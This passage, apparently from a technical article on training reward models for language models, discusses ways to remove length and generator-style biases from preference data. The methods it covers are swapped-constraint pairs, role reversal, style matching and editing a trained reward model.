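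RMGAP's design also suggests a way to build training pairs. A developer could take a 40-word response and a 320-word response, then pair them under two prompts, one asking for fewer than 50 words and the other for at least 300. Each response is chosen once and rejected once, so no feature of the responses alone, including length, can predict the label. The reward model has to use the constraint in the prompt. Length matching can't ensure this, and the method requires no extra responses.

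### Which remedies go with a single generator

Pairs with swapped constraints don't need to come from a single model. Seven models wrote RMGAP's responses, but recognising which model wrote a response doesn't help identify the right one, because every response is right equally often. Swapping can therefore replace single-source generation when a developer can write two constraints that reverse the label. Many properties can't be reversed this way. For example, nobody would ask for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

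Reversing roles also means giving up single-source generation, because it requires two generators. It is most useful for offsetting a bias in mixed-source data that a developer can't regenerate. Matching, rewriting and crossing styles work with both single-source and mixed-source data, but there is less to correct when one model wrote both responses.

Editing a trained reward model can directly reduce a fixed bonus for length, which single-source pairs cannot do. That bonus may come from the starting language model or from other training data. Editing is less promising against a preference for a particular model's writing, which Fein and colleagues argue is too entangled with content to be removed with a single direction. Correcting that preference still requires pairs of responses from different models.
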